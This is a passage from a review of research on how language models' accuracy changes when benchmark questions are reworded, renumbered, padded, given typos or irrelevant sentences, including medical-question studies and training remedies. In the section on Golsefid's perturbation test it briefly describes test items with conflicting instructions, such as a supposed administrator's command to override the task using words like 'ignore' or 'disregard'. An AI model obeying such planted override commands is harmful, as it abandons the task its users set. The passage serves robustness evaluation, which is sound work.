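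### Larger numbers

The variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. The critique in ICLR Blogposts pointed out that the template for the question about toys could never produce the original, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both outside the template's ranges. The critique then used two models' accuracy on plain additions to estimate how much the larger numbers would matter. Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations correctly in 86.6% of cases with numbers close to the original ones, and in 82.1% with the template's numbers. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the figures were 99.0% and 98.2%.

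Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and judged the increase unimportant. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with three calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. So arithmetic errors seem to explain much of the drop for some models but little of it for others.

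Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the questions. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants, far more than chance would produce. They then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Each extra digit adds about 1. In the original question about toys, 31, 8, 9 and 62 give a γ of 5.1, and in the variant, 71, 47, 30 and 238 give 7.4. Adding γ to the equation separates its effect from that of being a variant:

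log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ + uₜ

For Phi-2, each additional unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the extra 2.2 units in the variant about toys would cut those odds by almost half, regardless of any other changes.

For the eight models with significant drops, the table shows the odds ratio for variants before and after this adjustment. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the models wrote a short Python program and a computer did the arithmetic.

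| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio adjusted for γ | Still significant? | Change when writing code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes | +3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | −7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes | −2.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes | +3.9 |
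| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes | +7.1 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no | −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no | +2.4 |

After the adjustment, four drops remained significant, though only Phi-2's would still be significant after a correction for multiple tests. The other four were no longer significant, but the size of the numbers doesn't necessarily explain them. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved about halfway to 1 (no effect) on a logarithmic scale. Gemma-2b's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to make the drop non-significant but left most of the estimated effect.

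Phi-2 had the largest drop in accuracy, and the only one that was significant in every statistical test. The drop disappeared when Phi-2 wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, and its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%. The measure γ can miss part of a model's difficulty with arithmetic because it ignores fractions, decimals and the intermediate results of a calculation, whereas writing code removes the whole difficulty. The result therefore suggests that weak arithmetic was the main cause, although code also changes the format of the answer, and Phi-2 had left many questions blank under the original prompt.

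Długosz and colleagues also reworded the solutions in the eight worked examples. With each new format, the accuracy drops for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were no longer significant. Since larger numbers hadn't clearly affected these two models under the original prompt, Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned patterns from the original questions in training. They acknowledge that a strong sensitivity to format could produce the same result. When each worked solution began by listing the given quantities, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy on the variants rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, a bigger change than new numbers had caused. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions instead fell from 55% to 21% or 16%, depending on the rewording, largely because it returned many empty answers.

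Their explanation for Gemma-2b is less convincing. Its drop in accuracy disappeared with the quantities listed, and they infer that the list helped it keep track of which number belonged to which object. But the drop disappeared mostly because the model did worse on the original questions. Compared with a simpler rewording, its accuracy on the variants rose by only 3.6 points, while its accuracy on the originals fell by 9, from 21 right answers to 12.

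### The same numbers in a different story

All 20 models in that re-evaluation date from 2024 or earlier. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025, including the reasoning models o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each problem's numbers, calculation and answer but changed its story, so a question about the spread of a plague might become one about the spread of a rumour. Language models wrote the new versions, a program checked that the numbers matched, and two people reviewed every question. The tested models then answered each question at least five times.

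They applied the method to GSM8K, to the variants from GSM-Symbolic, and to GSM-Plus, another collection of altered GSM8K problems. The table shows the change in accuracy from GSM8K, in percentage points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 used their medium reasoning setting.

| Model | New numbers and names | New story | New numbers, names and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
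| GPT-5.1 | −5.2 | −4.5 | −11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Average of all 14 model settings | −2.4 | −4.0 | −8.3 |

All 14 model settings did significantly worse when the problems had a new story but the same numbers, so larger numbers can't explain the drops in the middle column. The average drop was 13.5 points when the new stories were combined with GSM-Plus, whose changes include different operations and irrelevant sentences.

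Singh and colleagues selected the questions in a way that probably inflates these drops. Before the main test, they had three other models try each new version. They kept a version that all three solved only if its wording was moderately similar to the original, which removed many of the easier versions. They didn't filter the original questions this way, so a model equally good at both would still tend to score lower on the new ones. At the strictest setting, which removed every version that all three models had solved, the average relative drop was about 28%, compared with 3% to 14% at the setting used for the results above.

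Some new versions are also less clear than the originals. In one problem, a customer has $1,100, buys four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so she bought 1,088 pretzels. In another version, the customer "spent" $1,100 and got 1% of her money back as change. The intended answer is still 1,088, but if she really spent $1,100 on the goods, it is 1,099. Singh and colleagues present the percentage version as one that is often harder for models, but a model that takes "spent" literally and answers 1,099 has not misread the question.

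Models sometimes do better on the changed version of a problem. Singh and colleagues found that in these cases the new version tended to clear up an ambiguity in the original. For example, one original problem didn't make clear how many weeks to count when working out a worker's pay for April, and the new version specifies four. They also found faulty versions with changed numbers, where the intended answer no longer followed from the question. Models sometimes gave that answer anyway, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation.

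### An added sentence that shouldn't matter

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant information to the problems. Długosz and colleagues left this change out of their re-evaluation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

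Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points, from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0%. The stronger models had smaller but still large drops. GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%, compared with above 92% for both on the variants without the additions. Unlike the drops on new numbers, these drops hold up against the statistical criticism. The critique in ICLR Blogposts found a significant decline in all 25 models.

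Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to improve the models' results by changing the worked examples in the prompt. In the first test, all eight examples were variants of the question without the irrelevant sentence, so a model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. In the second, the examples came from different questions, and each solution left out an irrelevant sentence. Llama-3-8B did no better in either test, though a few models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a great deal in the first.

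The added sentences may not all have been irrelevant. Apple, where most of the team worked, did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar sentences for 1,000 of the variants, with the published examples as a guide. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 usable results to be irrelevant. In one rejected sentence, three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the total. In one that passed, four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls.

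With all the sentences included, accuracy dropped by almost as much as in 2024. With only the 117 approved ones, the drops for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were between 0 and 2 points and could have been chance. The GPT-4o in this test was the version available when GSM-Symbolic came out, so the difference isn't due to progress since then. With 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 30. A second auditor approved about three times as many sentences, and the result was the same.

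This is good evidence that many of the apparent failures were reasonable readings of unclear questions, but some were real mistakes. Someone counting Oliver's kiwis would include the small ones. In another of the 2024 examples, the task is to calculate a customer's bill for school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. O1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices. The auditors in the 2026 test were also language models, so they may tend to call a sentence ambiguous when it is the sort that misleads language models. Human judgements of the same 945 sentences would help to show whether they do.

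Irrelevant material still causes trouble in harder subjects, such as the graduate economics in Akimitsu's test.

### Increasing the size of the change

Most of these experiments test one kind of change at one level of severity. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. A language model generated 5,673 altered questions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. Of these, 389 were intentionally unanswerable, so the correct response was to point this out. The rest kept the original answer.

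For each type of change, Golsefid looked for a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own score on the unaltered questions:

CP = min{k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)}

Here acc(Lₖ) is accuracy at level k, and L₀ is the set of unaltered questions. O4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 98.0% on L₀, so its threshold was 78.4%. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, scored 72.3%, so its threshold was 57.8%. Because each threshold is based on the model's own baseline, a weak model doesn't count as having collapsed just because its accuracy is low.

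| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
| Typos and similar noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Layout | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
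| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled every change to the wording, layout and surrounding text, even at the highest level. These changes included irrelevant sentences, which fits the finding that strong models can handle clearly irrelevant additions. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, while the weaker Phi-4-mini's never did, so resistance to distraction doesn't always increase with overall ability.

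"None" in the table means only that a model stayed above the threshold. O4-mini could lose 19 points without reaching a collapse point. The levels also aren't equivalent across types of change, because level 3 of rewording is based on how much of the text differs, while level 3 of conflicting instructions contains an explicit phrase such as "ignore" or "disregard".

The collapses shared by all four models are harder to interpret as sensitivity to form. The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a supposed administrator's command to override the task. Someone who types such a command may want the model to follow it, so the correct response may change. The unanswerable questions test for the opposite problem, a model that carries on as usual when the question has changed. The models recognised missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When a question rested on an impossible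 premise, Phi-4-mini flagged it in 47% of cases, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so in only 7% to 8%. In most of the remaining cases, those three models calculated a number.

Golsefid kept the original numbers, so a model that had memorised the answers to these well-known questions could also pass most of the tests. Singh and colleagues found that new numbers and names lowered newer models' accuracy by only 2.4 points on average, which limits how much of that accuracy could come from memorisation.

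For the 2024 models, the drop in accuracy on new numbers is weak evidence of sensitivity to form, because larger numbers and poor arithmetic explain a good part of it and most of the individual drops are small enough to be chance. There is better evidence in the answers that flip when only a name changes, and in the cases where models subtract the small kiwis mentioned in an added sentence, because neither change makes the arithmetic harder. For the 2025 models, a new story around the same numbers does seem to matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain because Singh and colleagues filtered out many of the easier versions.

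## The same question with different wording, typos or layout

Some experiments change only how a question is presented, keeping its facts and story the same. An influential early one used FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023. It varies features of a prompt that carry no meaning, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and measures the gap between the best and worst accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that the largest gap Sclar's team found was 76 percentage points. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found that rewording prompts could put Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst scores 45 points apart.

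These are extreme cases, but they helped spread the view that sensitivity to wording is a basic weakness of language models. Hua and colleagues challenged that view in 2025.

### Errors in the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark right answers as wrong. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each.

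On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method counts the most probable option as the model's choice and ignores what the model would write. This can give the wrong result when the prompt asks for a different kind of reply. One of the 12 versions includes an instruction to begin the answer with "I have chosen option", and four others number the options instead of lettering them. If the model is about to write "I", every option is an unlikely next token, and the most likely of them may not be the one the model would go on to choose. On NarrativeQA, a test about the plots of books and films, the conventional score depends on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years".

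When another model judged the written answers, most of the variation disappeared, as in the earlier example of Gemma-2. The models' ranking also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of prompt versions, for the same models under both methods. The last column breaks down the human marks described earlier, which cover one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judging model | Questions with the same human mark under all 12 versions |
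|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

Older models show the same effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 14 points under conventional scoring, and 56% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points under the judging model. Some of the large spreads in early papers may also come from scoring. Hua and colleagues didn't rescore FormatSpread's results, so it isn't clear how much of the 76-point spread would remain under a judging model.

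Their own human marks weaken the objection. Overall, 73% of questions kept the same mark, but only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Marking errors can't explain much of this on the multiple-choice tests, where the three annotators almost always agreed, and greedy decoding leaves little room for chance. Some of the changes may have other causes. Many GPQA questions are probably too hard for Gemma-2, so a new wording may only change its guess. On NarrativeQA the annotators disagreed more often, and the versions of MATH differed in their worked examples as well as their wording. Still, none of these explanations fits the changes on the much easier ARC-Challenge questions well, so some answers do seem to depend on the wording.

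### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* applies 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. They fall into four groups:

- **Word edits** introduce typos, remove short words, add spaces, or split and merge words.
- **Padding** puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the question.
- **Added text** gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
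- **Paraphrases** are new versions of the question by GPT-4o.

The table shows accuracy on the unedited questions and the largest drop in each group, in percentage points, for six of the eight main models. These questions came without worked examples.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
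| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word edits lowered every model's performance. Paraphrasing had little effect on any model except GPT-5, possibly because GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, made the language more standard and the questions easier to follow.

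However, the typos are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting them, far more than most people would leave in a question. In the two open models that *Brittlebench* tested for this, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, so an occasional slip should reduce accuracy much less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of only 1.5 points across all 15 edits, and GPT-5 lost 4.1.

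The edits changed the models' rankings because they affected some models more than others. Adding five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%. That put it below Qwen3-4B, which is half its size and fell from 75.7% to 68.5%. Edits reordered the six open models in 63% of cases, but some changed the order more than others. After an edit that put spaces around punctuation, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.91, little more than a swap between neighbouring models. After padding with line breaks, it was only 0.63.

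The objection about scoring also applies to some of these results. The instructions let the models reason first, but the software read only a letter inside a special answer tag. With the quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, which appears to be the source of the figure of about 21% in the summary of *Brittlebench*. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the model scored 10.7%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so a score this low suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. That is a real failure for any software that relies on the format, but it is not evidence that quotation marks disrupted the model's reasoning.

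Similar doubts apply to the tests in which models wrote longer answers. On the HumanEval programming problems, word edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, as in "return numbe r". A split variable name stops a program from running, so this edit changes more than the presentation. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, whereas Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points and did better with added text. But 65% is suspiciously low for a 2025 model of that size. The older and much smaller Gemma2-9b-it got 87% of the 100 GSM8K questions used to build GSM-Symbolic right, though with worked examples in the prompt. The scoring may have missed many of Qwen3-32B's correct answers even before the edits.

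In most of the open models, the edits accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were right, and in the two commercial models for more than a quarter. The human marks that Hua and colleagues collected can be put on the same scale. They report Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of how well the marks agree across the n versions of the prompt, and the share of variance due to the prompt is

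(1 − κ)(n − 1) / n

With 12 versions, this comes to 19% to 30%, depending on the benchmark. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about how serious the problem is, but their measurements for the stronger models are fairly close.

Each prompt ran only once, so these shares from *Brittlebench* include some chance variation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it performs when it reasons at length. It lost 3.7 points when extra spaces surrounded the punctuation, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.2, and the minimal reasoning may partly explain GPT-5's drop. O4-mini, which reasons before answering, never reached Golsefid's fairly lenient collapse point for rewording, typos or layout changes.

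### Asking the model to reason first

*Brittlebench* tests only one remedy, a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the six sets of questions with and without one, first using the unedited questions and then using versions with three of the most damaging word edits. The edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without a chain of thought, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with one. Reasoning reduced the drop from 2.8 points to 2.4, a statistically significant but small improvement.

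Both drops are much smaller than those in the main experiment, where the same three edits lowered the model's score by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. One possible reason is that this analysis left out questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer. It may also have given more weight to the larger benchmarks. If the excluded questions are the main reason, nearly half of the original drop came from answers in a format the software couldn't read.

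GPT-5 then graded the quality of the reasoning out of 100. The edits lowered the grade by about 2 points on average, and answers tended to be right more often when the grade was higher. *Brittlebench* concludes that reasoning helps mainly when the edit hasn't already damaged it. That is plausible, but the grader was given the correct answer, so its grades may partly reflect whether the model was right, even though its instructions said to ignore this.

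Sadrieh reviews other remedies that leave the model unchanged. A developer can search for a wording that works well, or put the question in several wordings and combine the answers. Another method, calibration, replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", to find which answers the model tends to give whatever the question is. The developer then corrects for that bias. All of these methods add work for each new task or question, and the model is as sensitive as before when the developer stops using them.

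### How two wordings move apart inside a model

Two papers from 2026 try to explain the sensitivity by looking inside models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the hidden states h₀ and h₁ that a model computes for two wordings of a question. They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a straight line near one point:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

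Here π(y | h) is the probability that the next token is y, normally the correct answer. The gradient, ∇log π, describes how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The size of the difference can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the hidden states:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

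If a model brought equivalent wordings close together, this limit would be low and the two probabilities would have to be similar. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent wordings grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. For comparison, they trained an image classifier, and in most of its layers, images of the same kind of object moved closer together. Their explanation is that language models don't group equivalent prompts in this way, so their outputs need not agree.

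The argument is incomplete because a high limit allows a large difference without causing one. The difference in output is also the same whichever layer's hidden states are used, so a limit that rises from layer to layer can't explain its size. And the straight-line approximation is least reliable when the two states are far apart.

A second experiment tests the cause more directly. At one layer, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state from one wording with the hidden state from the other, then let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the two wordings was 2.49 without the replacement. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. In terms of probability, the difference shrank from a factor of about 12 to a factor of about 2. The same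 pattern appeared in all 11 models. The hidden states clearly carry the difference, but some reduction was inevitable because the final hidden state determines the output, so replacing it at the very end would remove the difference completely.

The account does fit other findings. In most cases typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Typos also hurt performance more than paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The growing divergence that Han and colleagues found inside Mistral-7B is also consistent with the account. Liu and Chu report that, within a model family, models with a higher limit also score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But each family has only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two points, so this is weak evidence.

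Another of their results is that, in most of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the answer's logit than the question did. This variation doesn't necessarily change the model's choice, because a template that raises the logits of all the options equally leaves their relative probabilities the same.

### Which combinations of words change

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for the words whose influence changes. They hide some of the words in a question and record

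v = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct answer. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has only when all of them are present. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. For two words, the interaction is

I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Suppose v is 2.0 with both words, 0.3 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is then 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4, so most of the effect comes from the combination. For a set S of any size, the formula adds and subtracts v over all its subsets S′:

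I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

The interactions add up exactly to the model's output when the value with every word hidden is included. This is true of any function, so it doesn't prove that the model works by combining words in this way. The strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions came close to reproducing the output for every combination of hidden words in the tested examples, which is better evidence.

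One of their questions asks which animal does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. When they changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model changed its answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination went from favouring the right answer to counting slightly against it.

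Such changes were common. When a change of format altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed direction and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Even when the answer didn't change, most of them reversed or at least doubled or halved. Qin and colleagues turn this into a score by averaging the relative change

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

where a and b are the strengths of an interaction under two formats. It is 0 for no change and 2 for any reversal of direction. Across 50 open models, the average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These scores are high partly because small interactions count as much as large ones. One that shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 scores 1.64, though it may barely affect the output. Models with higher scores did, however, give less consistent answers.

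Four factors were associated with lower scores: training to follow instructions, a larger model, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Qin and colleagues suggest that a slight change of format can change which parts are used. All four factors mainly steadied interactions among a few words and had little effect on interactions among many words, which are the least stable.

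Larger models and worked examples seem to reduce sensitivity to prompt changes in many cases, but not all, so a developer would have to check each model. Sadrieh cites a result by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 to 15.6 points, between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. In *Brittlebench*, adding worked examples reduced Llama 3.3 70B's worst loss from padding from 6.7 points to 4.2 but increased Qwen3-8B's from 16.5 to 27.3.

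Both explanations describe how a change of wording reaches the next token. Neither follows it through a long chain of thought.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

Sadrieh tried to make models less sensitive to wording by training them on several versions of each question. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps. Each wording produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the step for every parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama-3.2-1B, 57% of the parameters had gradients in opposite directions for at least two wordings, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The wordings still agreed more than they conflicted. If the directions had been random, five wordings would have produced conflicts in about 94% of the parameters.

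Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, deals with these conflicts in three steps. Suppose four wordings give +0.6, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1 for one parameter.

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero. If +0.1 is among them, it becomes 0.
2. Add up what remains and keep the sign of the total. Here the total is +0.7, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the values with that sign. The average of +0.6 and +0.5 is 0.55, whereas an ordinary average of all four values would be 0.2.

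A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and two models with 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets with wordings written by people. Sadrieh then tested them on 11 other datasets, with kinds of task that weren't in the training data. The main measure of sensitivity was how much the score for each question varied across wordings, averaged over the questions that a model could answer in at least one wording.

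The measure compares wordings separately for each question because the best wording differs between questions. In the four-question example from the section on measurement, the best and worst wordings of each question differ by 0, 100, 100 and 0 points, an average of 50. The best and worst wordings overall differ by 25 points, so half of the gap depends on which wording goes with which question. In Sadrieh's experiments this share averaged 54%, so choosing the best overall wording would leave much of the sensitivity in place.

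On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE roughly halved the variation compared with the other training methods. Llama-3.2-1B lost some accuracy, but Qwen3-0.6B did not. Part of the improvement may be less useful than it looks, because a question drops out of the average if the model gets it wrong in every wording. If the model used to answer that question correctly in half of the wordings, the measured variation falls even though its answers have become worse. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama-3.2-1B had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way in every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong, as with model A in the first section.

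The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Wordings conflicted about as much in Llama-3.1-8B as in the small Llama model, so the method of combining the gradients probably doesn't suit LoRA. Even so, the best results for the larger models varied less than half as much as the best results for the small ones, and model size made more difference than the training method.

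Two older methods add an explicit penalty for inconsistency. PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for different wordings, and CoIN trains the model to give equivalent wordings similar hidden states. PPCL worked best of all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training with a single wording. On the Llama models it made the output probabilities more alike for familiar tasks and wordings, but not for new ones. CoIN did bring the hidden states closer together, but simpler training did as well or better. Applying Sadrieh's penalty at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer made the hidden states of equivalent prompts much more alike, but the model's answers were no more consistent. This is evidence against the idea that grouping equivalent prompts inside a model is enough to make it reliable.

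When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the possible answers, the models looked less sensitive than when they had to write an answer, the reverse of what Hua and colleagues found. Sadrieh's models had already learned to answer in the form each prompt required, so their written answers were easier to score. Comparing probabilities can hide sensitivity, because the score stays the same as long as the right option remains the most probable, even if its lead shrinks.

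Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement of the training data on three of the four models, but it didn't reduce the variation. Adding more wordings helped, though each addition helped less. After training, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34% of the average score for Llama-3.1-8B and 57% for Llama-3.2-1B. Sadrieh's wordings didn't include typos, so whether this kind of training would protect a model against them remains untested.

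## Patient questions described in different ways

When rewording a patient's symptoms changes a language model's answer, the new answer can keep someone who needs a doctor at home. Telling whether the change is an error is harder than in arithmetic, because a patient's choice of words can carry information about the illness. Researchers have tested models on exam questions, which have an answer key, and on messages from patients, for which doctors must decide the right recommendation.

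### Reworded exam questions

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama3) and three medical models (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. One kind of change replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and the other rearranged or rephrased sentences. Alkaeed drew 100 questions at random for each kind.

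Alkaeed counted 98% to 99% of responses as valid on the original questions, about 96% with synonyms and 93% to 95% with restructured sentences. Restructuring sentences lowered this share more than substituting synonyms did in all five models.

However, it isn't clear what counts as a valid response. Alkaeed gives the example of a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, whose correct diagnosis is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the description used synonyms, the model still chose this diagnosis but mislabelled the parts of its reply. When the sentences were restructured, it chose pulmonary oedema. Alkaeed marks the first reply as valid and the second as invalid, and the paper's conclusion calls similar percentages accuracy, so "valid" may mean that the diagnosis is right. But 98% would be implausibly high accuracy for models this old. The other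 measures record how closely a reply resembles a reference text and whether it follows the requested format, so they can fall even when the diagnosis is right.

Alkaeed describes BioLlama3 as the most robust model, but restructuring the sentences lowered its scores more than Llama3's on three of the four measures. On one measure of similarity to the reference, BioLlama3 lost 8.0 points and Llama3 lost 2.8. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are designed to analyse text, not to write it, and Alkaeed doesn't explain how the unmodified versions produced replies. Some of the synonyms are also doubtful, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to the body's sounds.

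In *RetiJev* (2026), training only on standard notes about eye disease made a very small model accurate but dependent on familiar wording. It classified 99.6% of new standard notes correctly, but only 83.0% of paraphrased ones. A model over 30 times its size, without this training, scored 87.2% on standard notes and 84.7% on paraphrases. When the training data included one paraphrase of each case, the small model's accuracy on paraphrases rose to 99.5%, and to 97.4% when a different language model had written them.

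### Typos, spaces and tone in patients' messages

A patient writing to a chatbot usually wants to know what to do, and the chatbot has no list of answers to choose from. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such open-ended questions, using 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. Each cancer case was a summary written by GPT-4 with a question from the patient. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama-3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

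They altered each message in nine ways and sampled three answers to every version at temperature 0.7. A language model then extracted three recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test, referral or other medical resource. They also resampled answers to the unaltered messages, which let them subtract the changes that occur by chance.

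The table shows results for managing at home, in percentage points above the rate for unaltered messages. The last column counts patients whom the models newly advised to stay at home, wrongly according to doctors' answers.

| Edit | Recommendation changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
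| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
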